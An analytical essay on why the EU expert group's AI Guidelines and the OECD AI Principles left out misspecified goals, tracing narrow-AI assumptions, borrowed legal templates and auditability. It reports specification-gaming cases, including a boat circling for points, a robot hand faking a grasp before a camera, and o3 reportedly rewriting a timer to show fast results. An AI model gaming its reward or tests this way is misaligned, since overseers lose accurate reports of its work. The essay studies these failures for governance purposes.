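Members fought over whether AGI was realistic, and goal alignment came into the argument only because it was in a footnote about AGI. Nothing in the two texts or Smuha's account shows anyone proposing that the maker of an ordinary system should check whether its goal was the intended one. Such a proposal could have been added, because the list of ten requirements was "non-exhaustive" and the group invited the public to suggest more methods and more questions for the assessment list. A lack of mature methods would not have ruled it out, since the group made explainability part of a requirement while calling it an open challenge for neural networks. The group also listed areas where developers still lacked good methods, such as building equity into machine learning and resisting biased or corrupted data, but goal alignment is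 not among its examples.

In the December draft, footnote 20 is on page 13 and the requirements begin on page 14. The quarrel between Metzinger and his opponents explains why the footnote was cut, but not why the requirements had no entry on goals, since they already lacked one when the footnote was still there.

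## Drafting for narrow machine-learning systems

The members of the Expert Group fought over machines that did not exist, but they wrote their requirements for products that people could already buy. This suggests a simple explanation for the missing entry on goals: the drafters had narrow AI in mind, and narrow AI did not seem to need one. No drafter set out the reasoning in full, but one can reconstruct it from the texts:

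1. Every deployed system does one task or a few.
2. A person gives the system its goal, and the system cannot choose another.
3. If the goal is a bad one, a person therefore chose badly.
4. The remedy is to put duties on people, so a list of properties for systems needs no entry on goals.

The claims about single tasks and given goals appear in the documents almost word for word. The rest is inference, and it is open to question because a person can intend a good goal but give the system a different one.

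### Goals that people give to machines

In April 2018 the European Commission described AI as systems that analyse their environment and act, with some autonomy, "to achieve specific goals", but did not say where the goals come from. When the AI HLEG rewrote this description for its definition paper in December, it added that the systems are "designed by humans" and act "given a complex goal". The group revised the definition again for the final Guidelines in April 2019 but kept both phrases. Throughout the project, then, AI was defined as something that works toward a goal supplied by someone else.

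The same assumption shaped the group's view of autonomy. In a footnote to the draft Guidelines, the AI HLEG sorted systems into five levels. At the lower levels, it put responsibility on the developer, who has built in the basic assumptions. Systems at the fourth level have "operational autonomy", meaning they can set their own actions or plans once someone gives them goals. Systems have more freedom over their methods at higher levels, but the group described no level at which a system might end up with a goal that nobody meant to give it.

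The draft also divided trustworthiness into two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. The group defined ethical purpose as the development, deployment and use of AI in line with fundamental rights and core values, so the term refers to the purpose of the people involved. It included robustness, a property of the technology, because people with good intentions can still cause harm if they lack technical skill. The maker of the office robot has a good purpose, and the robot works as built. The error occurred in turning that purpose into a reward rule, a step that neither component clearly includes.

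This picture predates the frameworks. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell calls it the "standard model" of AI research: "we define the objectives; and the machine does the rest". He traces it to the economic idea of rationality, which early AI researchers adopted as their notion of intelligence.

The group's definition drew on the 2009 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which warns about a vacuum cleaner scored by how much dirt it picks up in a shift. The machine can get a high score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again, so the textbook recommends rewarding a clean floor instead. This example describes a misspecified objective in a very simple machine, but as a lesson for designers, which fits the idea that a bad goal is a person's mistake. The 2020 edition, published a year after the Guidelines, went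 further and criticised the standard model itself for assuming that people can give a machine a complete and correct objective.

Other governments adopted the group's view of AI. *What is AI?*, a chapter of Norway's national AI strategy, reproduced the group's diagram of the field and said that AGI was still a long way off. It also cautioned that a system built for a narrow area can still be powerful. "Narrow" refers only to the number of tasks a system can do, so a narrow system can still have large effects or the wrong goal.

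### What engineers specify precisely

The Guidelines' sentence about engineers who "precisely specify" a system's targets seems to conflict with the definition paper, where the group wrote that machine learning is for problems that "cannot be precisely specified".

One can reconcile these sentences. An engineer who wants a machine to recognise dirty floors cannot write down rules for what dirt looks like, so she uses machine learning. She still specifies exactly which number the training should improve, such as the share of test pictures that the machine labels correctly. The group's sentence in the Guidelines is true of that number, but defining the number more precisely does not settle whether it captures what she wants.

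Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, uses self-driving cars as an example in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). People asked what they want from a self-driving car will say it should avoid collisions. An engineer can write that as a formula, but a car designed only to avoid collisions drives too slowly, and passengers have many other preferences they didn't mention.

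The definition paper is least consistent on reinforcement learning. Near the end, the group wrote that systems receive their goal from a human being, but two pages earlier it had explained that a system trained by reinforcement learning has the goal of maximising "the positive reward received". On that account, a person supplies the reward signal and the system pursues reward, which matches the person's goal only if the reward is right.

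The paper also describes a learning system that judges an action's success by perceiving its result, which is why the office robot counts a covered camera as a success.

### Narrow systems that had already gone wrong

By the time the draft came out, researchers had published many cases of simple systems that satisfied the written goal and missed the intended one. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of the AI company OpenAI, describes the best-known case, an agent the company trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players understand that they should finish the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for making progress, and the agent's reward was the score. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over, and it circled there,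 timing its turns to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and dozens of colleagues collected similar stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In digital evolution, a program scores many candidate designs, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. In the 1990s Karl Sims used it to produce simulated creatures that could move, scoring them by their speed over the ground. Some evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over, because a falling body moves fast. In another experiment, researchers used evolution to repair faulty sorting software. The score depended on whether the numbers in the output were in order, and the evolved software returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order.

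The problem also occurs in physical hardware. Amodei and colleagues cite an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce a circuit that keeps time, but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby PC.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, began a public list of such cases in April 2018. In one entry, which is similar to the office robot, people judged through a camera whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. Another entry describes a real robot vacuum. A programmer reported in November 2018 that he had rewarded it for moving fast and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors, and that it learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers at the back. The Expert Group published its own floor-cleaning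 example a month later.

These cases are in the past, but the behaviour has persisted in far more capable systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3, when asked to speed up a program, had rewritten the timer to show a fast result. The long-winded language models of 2026 are another case.

Every system on Krakovna's list in 2018 fits the group's description of narrow AI. Each did one task, with a goal that a person set and the system did not change. The drafters' premises were therefore true of these systems, yet the systems still behaved in ways their designers did not intend.

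### Toy problems and designers' mistakes

A drafter could fairly reply that nobody sells a system that fails as obviously as the boat circling in a lagoon. Amodei and colleagues partly agreed, writing that in simple systems such problems may not occur, or engineers may be able to correct them without much harm. The owner of an advertising system with an obviously broken objective will notice in testing or when results turn bad, and will lose some revenue for a while. They also thought that systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, have relatively limited potential to cause harm. Most AI products in 2018 were probably of this kind.

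But they added that wrong objectives can go undetected inside a larger system. In their example, advertising software uses clicks to learn which adverts people find useful, and displays popular adverts in larger type. Larger adverts get more clicks, so an advert with a brief burst of popularity can become permanently dominant. Clicks then mostly reflect the size of the type, but the problem is hard to notice because clicks are high.

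The Expert Group itself named the most exposed products when its definition paper listed online recommendation systems and marketing as usual applications of reinforcement learning. These were already among the most widely used AI systems in the world. One recommendation may do little harm, but a recommendation system makes them for millions of people at a time. GCRI's example is an algorithm that promotes extremist content because such content raises engagement. Quanta Magazine makes the same point about YouTube, whose engineers probably did not intend to radicalise anyone, and quotes the AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who says that current methods put "a lot of burden on the designers" to foresee what their incentives will do.

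Designers' mistakes in setting objectives have common causes that will catch competent people too, according to Amodei and colleagues. They thought this was missing from the view that, because bad objectives are designers' mistakes, duties on designers are the right response and the system needs no property of its own. Hadfield-Menell's remark might seem to support that view, and so the drafters. One common cause is that a designer usually can't measure what she wants directly, so she rewards something that usually goes along with it. In their example, a cleaning robot's success rises with the amount of bleach it uses, but if the designer rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The link between bleach and cleanliness was real, but it broke once the robot had a reason to exploit it. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure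 when people turn it into a target.

The Guidelines' treatment of bias is a better argument against the "designers' mistakes" view. In the draft's glossary, the AI HLEG wrote that humans design AI systems and may therefore inject their own bias into them, often through the choice of training data. The group traced bias back to people, yet still made non-discrimination one of its ten requirements. It asked developers to look for bias in the data and in the trained system, whatever their intentions. A wrong reward also comes from a person, usually by accident, and an examiner can find it by looking at the system. The human origin of these faults therefore can't explain why the group wrote a requirement for bias but not for wrong rewards.

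### Specification, robustness and assurance

In September 2018, three months before the draft, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind published *Building safe artificial intelligence*, which divided AI safety into three areas. These areas make it easier to see what the frameworks covered.

| Area | What it concerns | Coverage in the Guidelines and OECD Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Whether the system does what people actually want | A few general phrases, such as "behave as intended" |
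| Robustness | Whether the system copes with attacks, errors and unfamiliar situations | A requirement of its own in the Guidelines and a principle in the OECD text |
| Assurance | Whether people can monitor the system and intervene | Human oversight, traceability, explanation and audit |

In discussing specification, the DeepMind researchers distinguished what people want, what engineers write down and what the system does. In the boat race, people wanted a fast finish, the engineers wrote down the score, and the boat went round in circles. The written goal can fail to match what people want, as with the robot that covers its camera, or the system's behaviour can fail to match the written goal, as with the robot that learned to vacuum carpets.

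The group's testing advice mostly addresses the step from written goal to behaviour, so it would probably catch the problem with the carpet robot. In the draft, the group advises testers to check that a system's plans are consistent with its inputs and that its commands do not violate "previously defined policies". These checks would not help with the boat unless someone had written a policy against going in circles, because circling is consistent with everything the engineers wrote down.

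The group did address the step from wish to written goal in one passage. It recommended "by-design" methods, such as privacy-by-design and security-by-design, which make "precise and explicit links" between the abstract principles a system should respect and the decisions engineers make when building it. A developer who follows this method has to show how an idea like privacy became particular features of the code. The method would also have worked for an idea like a clean office, but the group applied it only to law and ethical values. It seems to have assumed that the task itself needed no such translation, since engineers specify it precisely.

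Specification was the least developed of the three areas in practice, and in 2019 examiners had few established methods for assessing a reward rule. The drafters could have left it out for that reason even if they had seen the problem, but that reason concerns testing, not whether systems are narrow.

### What the focus on narrow systems explains

The focus on narrow AI explains quite well why the frameworks don't discuss AGI. If every product does one task, a requirement about machines that rewrite their own values applies to none of them, and a firm would be right to ignore it. Drafters could reach this conclusion whatever they believed about when AGI would arrive.

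A focus on narrow systems does not explain why the AI HLEG left out misspecified objectives, because the group included another laboratory finding about such systems. In its draft, it warned that tiny changes to the input can make an image classifier mistake a school bus for an ostrich. Researchers had discovered this in experiments on narrow systems, as they had the circling boat, and few people had encountered it in a product. The group nevertheless wrote that developers need to limit such errors, and it made resistance to attack part of its robustness requirement. A drafter thinking only of present-day narrow systems had as much reason to include misspecified objectives as these classifier errors.

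If this explanation is right, goals should have received more attention once general-purpose models spread. The timing fits, since the OECD dropped "human-defined" from its definition a year after ChatGPT came out. The OECD said it wanted to reflect a scientific consensus that objectives may be implicit and that some systems can learn new ones. One of its examples is ChatGPT, whose objectives were not programmed directly but acquired partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. But the other example is a self-driving car that follows traffic rules and does not "know" that they are there to protect lives. The car is a narrow system, so the OECD could have used the same example in 2019.

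The change was to a definition, so it did not require anyone to check objectives. In a memorandum on the new wording, the OECD (2024) said it aimed to keep its AI Principles relevant and technically sound.

The European Commission has since drawn the distinction more sharply, in guidance published in early 2025 on what counts as an AI system. *The European Commission recently issued a formula for identifying Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, explains that a system's objectives are internal to it, while its intended purpose, the use its maker specifies, is "externally oriented", and the two may differ. The office robot's purpose is to clean, but its objective is to see no dirt. The distinction applies to a robot vacuum as much as to a chatbot, and a drafter in 2018 could have added a question to the assessment list asking whether the system's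 objective matches its purpose.

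## Data protection, product safety and medical ethics as templates

In 2018, drafters of AI frameworks could take the question of what a system was for from existing law. European data protection law already required organisations to declare a purpose, and European product law required manufacturers to state an intended use. Perhaps the drafters built their lists of requirements from older frameworks like these, and left out a machine's own goals because none of those frameworks covered them. If so, each requirement should have a precedent in one of the older fields, and the drafters should have left some sign of borrowing.

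### Three sets of existing rules

The newest of these models was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It took effect on 25 May 2018, about a month before the Expert Group first met. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the person or organisation that "determines the purposes and means" of using the data. A controller must specify a purpose for using the data, keep it accurate and secure, and be able to demonstrate compliance, which the GDPR calls accountability. Before any high-risk use, the controller must assess the impact on people's rights. People also have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

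Under EU product safety law, legislators set broad "essential requirements", such as that a machine should not injure its operators, and standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer states the product's intended purpose, then looks for hazards in that use and in any misuse it can reasonably foresee. Before sale, it checks the product against the essential requirements. This check, called a conformity assessment, involves an independent body for riskier products.

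Medical ethics supplied principles instead of legal duties. In a 1979 textbook, the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. A surgeon who follows them expects the operation to help, limits the harm it does, gets the patient's consent and allocates scarce beds fairly. *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) applied the four to AI and added a fifth, explicability. The Expert Group's draft adopted all five.

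### The seven requirements and their ancestors

Smuha divides the seven requirements into 23 parts, and one can compare each with earlier rules in data protection, product safety and medical ethics. A match is close if an earlier rule imposed much the same duty, and loose if the rule shares a word or an aim but applies to something else.

| Requirement | Close match | Loose match | No source in the three fields |
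|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Assessing effects on rights and allowing informed choice, from the GDPR | Human supervision, from emergency-stop rules for machines | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, from the GDPR; fallback plans and reliability, from product law | Accuracy, from the GDPR | None |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy and control of access, from the GDPR | Quality of data, from the GDPR | None |
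| Transparency | Telling people about a system and its limits, from the GDPR and product instructions | Traceability and explanation, from the GDPR | None |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | None | Avoiding bias, from medical ethics; consulting those affected, from the GDPR | Accessibility |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | None | Environment, social effects, democracy |
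| Accountability | Audit, reporting of harm and redress, from the GDPR and product law | Handling trade-offs, from medical ethics | None |

There are eleven close matches, eight loose ones and four parts with no source, although another reader could reasonably move several entries by one column. Lawyers saw the resemblance at the time. The law firm Gowling WLG, reading the requirements from a data protection angle, connected human agency and oversight with the right concerning automated decisions.

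Some of the matches between the Guidelines and the GDPR are looser than they appear. Accuracy under the GDPR means that records about a person, such as an address or a date of birth, are correct. The Guidelines apply the word to a system's judgements, which can be wrong even when the records are correct. The match on explanation is also loose, because the GDPR gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, and legal scholars disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to have a decision explained.

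The four parts without a source in the three fields count against the strict form of the explanation. Each has a precedent elsewhere. The AI HLEG linked accessibility to the United Nations convention on the rights of people with disabilities, and it took its idea of sustainability from development policy. One could therefore say that the group listed properties that some respectable text had already recognised, but this version explains very little, because European law is so large that almost anything has a precedent in it, including goal alignment. Under a 1999 EU directive on consumer sales, goods had to be fit for any particular purpose that the buyer had made known and the seller had accepted. Someone who bought the camera-covering robot for her home after telling the shop that she wanted clean floors could have returned it.

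### Models the drafters acknowledged

The draft Guidelines cite some of the templates the group used, which is better evidence of copying than similar wording. Privacy, security and accountability are ordinary terms in public policy, so two committees can arrive at them without one copying the other.

The borrowing from medical ethics is the best documented of the three. The AI HLEG noted that Beauchamp and Childress had first proposed four of its five principles "in a medical context". To show how a right leads to a practical value, it traced informed consent, the textbook medical case, back through autonomy to human dignity. It cited the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on biology and medicine, as a precedent for deriving ethics from rights. According to Smuha, the group's first theoretical input was a statement on AI by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New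 Technologies, which a representative presented at the opening meeting in June 2018. The European Group advises the Commission and began in 1991 as a panel on the ethics of biotechnology.

The group also acknowledged data protection law, mostly where personal data were involved. Its assessment list includes a question about whether the system is "GDPR compliant". Among the methods it recommended was privacy-by-design, which the GDPR had already made a legal duty. The group called such methods "X-by-design", a template that keeps the method and leaves the subject open. In her account of the consultation, Smuha compares the reasoning of commenters who wanted the Guidelines to cover systems made outside Europe with the way the GDPR applies to foreign companies.

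The evidence that product safety law served as a template is mostly shared vocabulary. The draft mentions "safety legislation" in passing and cites no product directive. Its assessment list does resemble a product file, with questions about foreseeable uses, accidental or malicious misuse, usage scenarios and the limitations of "the product". But the Guidelines don't include the central procedure of product law, a conformity assessment that the maker must complete before sale. The Commission proposed it for high-risk AI in a White Paper of February 2020. *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, a Tagesspiegel Background article by Expert Group members Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, judged it the strongest proposal in the White Paper and traced the idea to technology ethics, without mentioning product law. The Expert Group may also have seen product rules as outside its task, because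 in 2018 the Commission had set up a separate expert group on liability and new technologies, whose tasks included the directive on defective products.

The drafters said they had derived the requirements from fundamental rights and the principles that follow from them. There is no reason to doubt their sincerity, and Smuha describes starting from rights as an important step towards agreement among 52 people. But while rights explain the inclusion of privacy and non-discrimination well, they are a poor explanation for fallback plans or reproducibility, which no charter mentions. The group's argument for starting from rights also supported borrowing in general. It said that building on "decades of consensual application" would give clarity to users, investors and innovators, and it adopted AI4People's principles because it believed in "the benefits of convergence". The group had nine months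 and needed consensus, so it had good reason to prefer material its members already accepted.

### Purposes that belong to people

In data protection law, a purpose is by definition the controller's. Suppose the office robot's maker stores the camera images and declares that it uses them for cleaning. A data protection authority would ask whether the company also uses them for something else, such as checking when staff arrive. If it does not, the company has kept to its purpose. The authority would not consider the reward rule that led the robot to cover its camera, because that rule is not a use of anyone's data by the company.

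The same applies to a media website that collects click data for the declared purpose of personalisation. An authority can stop the firm from selling that data to an insurer. But if the algorithm learns that extremist videos bring more clicks, the firm is still using the data for its declared purpose.

Product law requires a closer examination of the robot, but the focus is still on people and parts. The manufacturer states that the robot is for cleaning office floors, then considers foreseeable misuse (someone may try to ride on it), faults (the battery may overheat) and the surroundings (it may fall down the stairs). A robot that covers its camera so that it sees no dirt fits under neither misuse nor faults, because its users are careful and its parts work. It also injures nobody, and under general safety law a useless machine is a matter between the maker and its customers.

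The rules for medical devices are stricter. Under the EU regulation of 2017, software that counts as a medical device must be designed for "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". This is probably the closest precedent for the Guidelines' question about whether a system meets its goals, purposes and intended applications. A maker also needs clinical evidence of what the device achieves, so software trained on a badly chosen reward would often fail because of its results. But the examiner would compare those results with the stated use and would have no particular reason to ask what goal the software had learned to pursue.

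Floridi and colleagues apply medical ethics to AI by asking whether humans are the patient who receives the "treatment" of AI, the doctor who prescribes it, or both. In each case AI takes the place of a drug, which has effects but no aims. Smuha similarly writes that AI is "nothing more than an application, system or tool". The committee behind the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence and data protection* (2019), adopted while the Expert Group was revising its draft, described AI applications as a potentially "useful tool for decision making".

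The Expert Group defined AI as systems that act on a complex goal, but it took most of its requirements from fields that deal with things without goals, such as drugs and customer databases. This mismatch is probably the best argument for the template explanation, and it does not depend on showing that anyone copied a particular sentence.

### Forty-seven principles in five

AI4People added explicability to the four principles of medical ethics, so a template can be extended. This is a reasonable objection to the argument that the templates account for the omission of goal alignment. The way Floridi and colleagues worked helps to explain why they added explicability and not goal alignment.

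Floridi and colleagues collected 47 principles from six documents and compared them with the four from medicine, because they thought bioethics was the branch of applied ethics most like the ethics of digital technology. The four fitted "surprisingly well", but they didn't fully cover understanding AI decisions and holding someone to account for them, which all six documents referred to in some way. A fifth principle, explicability, covers both through the questions "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?" Floridi and colleagues concluded that the five principles capture the meaning of all 47.

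This method favors recurring ideas. Explicability appeared in all six documents, while only the Asilomar principles had an entry called value alignment. Floridi also had a reason to see explanation as a gap in the law, because he had co-written a 2017 paper that found no right to an explanation in the GDPR.

Material on goal alignment dropped out at several points along the way:

- From the second version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, Floridi and colleagues used only the general principles. The section on AGI, which dealt with badly specified objectives, was in the same document.
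- An earlier version of the analysis, by Cowls and Floridi, in *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework* (June 2018), left out the five Asilomar principles on research, as too closely tied to the practicalities of AI development. Under one of these, the Future of Life Institute asks how to make future systems "do what we want without malfunctioning or getting hacked", and what values AI should be aligned with.
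- The value alignment principle itself stayed in the count, but Floridi and colleagues never quote it, although they cite Asilomar under all five of their headings.

Under autonomy they instead quote a neighbouring Asilomar principle, that humans should choose whether to delegate decisions "to accomplish human-chosen objectives". This concerns who chooses the objective, but none of the five headings is devoted to whether the system then pursues it.

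AI4People's principle of non-maleficence is broad enough to cover misaligned goals. Floridi and colleagues found that their sources did not make clear whether people or machines should refrain from harm, and concluded that harm from either should be prevented, including harm from "the unpredicted behaviour of machines". A misaligned system that hurts someone therefore breaches the principle. But the principle only requires preventing the harm and gives no guidance on looking for its cause in the system's objective.

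Besides its ethics, medicine could have given AI frameworks a lesson about measurement. Doctors often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they measure a stand-in. In the 1980s they gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed their irregular heartbeats. This closely resembles a robot that earns a perfect score while the office is still dirty. Floridi and colleagues recommended an EU agency for AI similar to the European Medicines Agency, with monitoring after release as for medicines, so they knew of drug regulation as a model. They could also have taken from clinical trials the principle that developers should check whether what they measure is what people want,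 which is as much a part of medicine as informed consent.

### The OECD and its privacy guidelines of 1980

The OECD's *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) were a possible template for its AI principles. They were the first internationally agreed privacy principles and, like the AI principles, took the form of a Council Recommendation. Their eight basic principles include purpose specification, security safeguards, openness and accountability.

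In 2016 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Proposed Principles in “AI R&D Guideline”*, suggested that G7 ministers begin work on an international guideline for AI research and development, "referring" to the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security. Its eight proposed principles include transparency, security, privacy and accountability, which all have some counterpart in the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines. They also include controllability, meaning that humans can control the system, which has no counterpart there and is close to the concerns of alignment researchers. The OECD's 2019 AI principles did not give controllability a heading.

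The strongest textual parallel is between the last principles of the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines and its 2019 AI principles. The first makes data controllers accountable for measures that give effect to "the principles stated above", and the second makes AI actors accountable for respecting "the above principles". When the OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory, Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy organisation, also pointed to the influence of the privacy guidelines (EPIC, 2020). He may have meant their influence on privacy law in general, and a privacy campaigner has an interest in the connection.

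Other evidence weakens the case that the 1980 text was the model for the AI principles. The OECD had a closer model available in the Expert Group's work. Smuha reports that several people sat on both expert groups, that the Commission was itself a member of the OECD's, and that the OECD chose to use the Expert Group's term "trustworthy AI". The two OECD texts may also resemble each other because similar disagreements shaped both. Clarke, a critic of the AI principles, sees in the history of the privacy guidelines a tension between the United States and other countries over how far to regulate companies. Any text that both sides can sign is likely to be short and general. A later report, described on the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page, maps the privacy principles onto the AI ones, but the two lists could correspond even if neither was modelled on the other.

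The biggest difficulty for explaining the omission by older templates is the OECD's description of its own scope. The OECD presented the AI Recommendation as a complement to its existing standards on privacy, digital security and responsible business conduct, and said that it "focuses on policy issues that are specific to AI". This explains why privacy has no heading among the five principles, although it was the OECD's best-known subject in the field. It also means the OECD's experts were supposed to look for issues the older templates did not cover. A machine pursuing a goal its makers did not intend is highly specific to AI, so the templates explain the wording of some of the OECD's principles much better than they explain the omission of goal alignment.

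## The demand for auditable requirements

Inspectors who enforce data protection and product safety law need evidence they can check. An authority can demand a company's records on personal data, and a laboratory can overheat a battery to see whether it catches fire. Perhaps the Expert Group took the same approach and listed only auditable requirements, meaning ones that an outside examiner can check from tests, records or documents. It would then have left out goal alignment because nobody in 2019 knew how to check a system's goals.

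The group's instructions lend this some support. Smuha calls the step from principles to practice "so far uncharted territory" and writes that the group wanted to keep the Guidelines from becoming an "empty PR-exercise". A firm can easily endorse a requirement that nobody can check. The members also had reason to think their requirements might later become law. In their policy recommendations of June 2019, they asked the EU to consider mandatory auditability, and oversight before use, for AI with a significant impact on people's lives.

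Goal alignment also had no accepted test. The IEEE committee had listed third-party evaluation of value alignment as an open issue in 2016, and no standard had settled it by 2019. A conscientious member of the group could have argued that it is dishonest to require something no firm can demonstrate. There is no record of anyone making this argument, so it has to be tested against how the group treated other properties that were hard to check.

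### The assessment list and ALTAI

The AI HLEG had less confidence in the assessment list than in the rest of the Guidelines. Smuha reports that the first two chapters had been discussed a good deal, but that members remained sceptical about releasing the third, which contains the list, by the deadline. In its December draft, the group had promised "specific metrics", with questions and actions for each, but in April 2019 it published questions without metrics and called them a pilot version.

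Organisations tested the list between June and December 2019 and gave feedback through a survey, interviews and an online forum. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's page *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The High-Level Expert Group on AI presented the revised list, usually known as ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. According to the group's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the website that hosts ALTAI, the feedback concerned feasibility, content, structure and the relation to existing rules. In response, the group shortened the list, separated legal obligations from recommendations and removed many adjectives that were open to interpretation.

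These are typical questions from the 2020 version, with the evidence an auditor could have collected at the time:

| Requirement | Question to the firm, in short | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Is there a procedure to stop the system safely? | A demonstration |
| Technical robustness and safety | Is there a process to monitor whether the system meets its intended goals? | The monitoring plan and its results |
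| Privacy and data governance | Has the firm assessed the impact on data protection? | The written assessment |
| Transparency | Does the firm survey users on whether they understand the system's decisions? | Survey forms and replies |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Does the firm use metrics to test its definition of fairness? | Error rates for each group of people |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Could the system harm society or democracy? | The firm's own written opinion |
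| Accountability | Can independent third parties audit the system? | Logs, and a contract that gives auditors access |

The firm answers these questions itself, and the website turns the answers into a chart of how well the firm thinks it meets each requirement, with some recommendations. *How to complete ALTAI*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, says the group does not guarantee that a system assessed this way is compliant. *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), on the technology law blog Inside Global Tech, pointed out that the list was not mandatory, that firms could ignore parts of it, and that no certification scheme existed to show who had followed it. An outside examiner could check many of the answers if a firm allowed it, but the group did not require this.

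The question about goals improved slightly in revision. In the draft, firms had to consider whether their products "meet goals, purposes and intended applications". The 2020 version changed this to whether the system is "meeting the intended goals", which refers more clearly to what the engineer wanted rather than what she wrote down. The new wording still doesn't help with the office robot if the firm monitors only the reward.

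The draft's documentation rules did not mention the objective, and this gap is harder to excuse. To make a learning system auditable, a firm had to explain how it trained the system. The group specified that this meant describing how the firm gathered and selected the data and whether any of it was personal. An auditor of the office robot could therefore have received the history of every training picture without seeing the robot's reward rule. That rule may be a few lines long and would have been among the easiest documents in the file to hand over.

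### Listed properties that lacked a test

The group acknowledged that it did not limit itself to requirements that could be strictly checked. In the draft, it wrote that some methods for achieving trustworthy AI existed, others needed improvement, and others "do not yet exist today". It said auditability itself could be achieved only "to a certain extent", and thought that regulators would have to develop new tools before they could audit AI systems.

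The order of the work also counts against the argument. The group derived the requirements from its ethical principles and then wrote questions for them, all before the pilot. If checkability had decided what went on the list, the pilot would have been the obvious time to drop the entries that had failed, particularly since participants had complained about feasibility. But ALTAI has the same seven requirements as the Guidelines, and only the questions changed.

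Still, the listed properties may have had partial measures that goal alignment lacked, and the comparison comes out differently for each of them.

Fairness could be tested. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how often three commercial systems misjudged a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. An auditor can repeat that test with a set of photographs and a spreadsheet. Choosing a definition of fairness is harder, because three reasonable definitions can't all hold at once except in special cases, as Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The group sensibly had firms state which definition they used. Goal alignment had no comparable measure in 2019, so the argument from auditability is strong when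 the comparison is with fairness.

It works much less well for **explainability**, because the tools for explaining neural networks were unreliable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's decision. When the researchers replaced a network's learned values with random ones, which destroys whatever it has learned, some of the methods still produced much the same highlights. An auditor relying on one of those methods would have seen something close to an outline of the object in the picture. The group listed explainability anyway, and in ALTAI it avoided this problem by asking whether the firm explains decisions to users and surveys them on whether they understand. Such a survey can show that users are satisfied with an explanation even when the explanation is false.

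Societal well-being had almost no tests apart from measurable items such as energy use. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a prototype that brakes a car automatically when it detects a pedestrian. They imagined a supplier selling the system to a car manufacturer and concluded that the supplier could not address the larger societal and environmental questions alone.

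Even safety was less settled than it looks. Borg and colleagues explain that ISO 26262, the main standard for safety functions in cars, does not fit machine learning. It prescribes checks such as code reviews and tests that exercise all of the code, but nobody writes a neural network's behaviour as code. They also found ALTAI's questions on robustness and safety very broad, which leaves developers to argue that they have done enough.

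By this comparison, goal alignment in 2019 was much harder to check than fairness, about as hard to check as explainability and probably easier to check than effects on democracy. A rule allowing only checkable properties would have excluded all of these except fairness.

The European Commission applied a stricter rule later, when it drafted binding law. Its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act made data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness legal duties for high-risk systems, with a conformity assessment to check them. It left environmental sustainability, accessibility and consulting the people affected to voluntary codes of conduct. This split is what one would expect if the drafters wanted requirements that an inspector could enforce. The Expert Group had kept all three of the voluntary items in 2019, when goal alignment was first left out.

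### Two different checks

Goal alignment requires comparing the written goal with the intended one and finding out what the trained system has learned to pursue. The claim that nobody in 2019 could check a system's goals also conflates these two checks, and the first is much easier than the second.

An auditor can check the written goal without specialized science by reading the reward rule, asking the engineer how a system might satisfy it without doing the job, and comparing the reward with a separate measurement of how well the job was done. These checks will miss some mistakes, just as financial audits miss some fraud.

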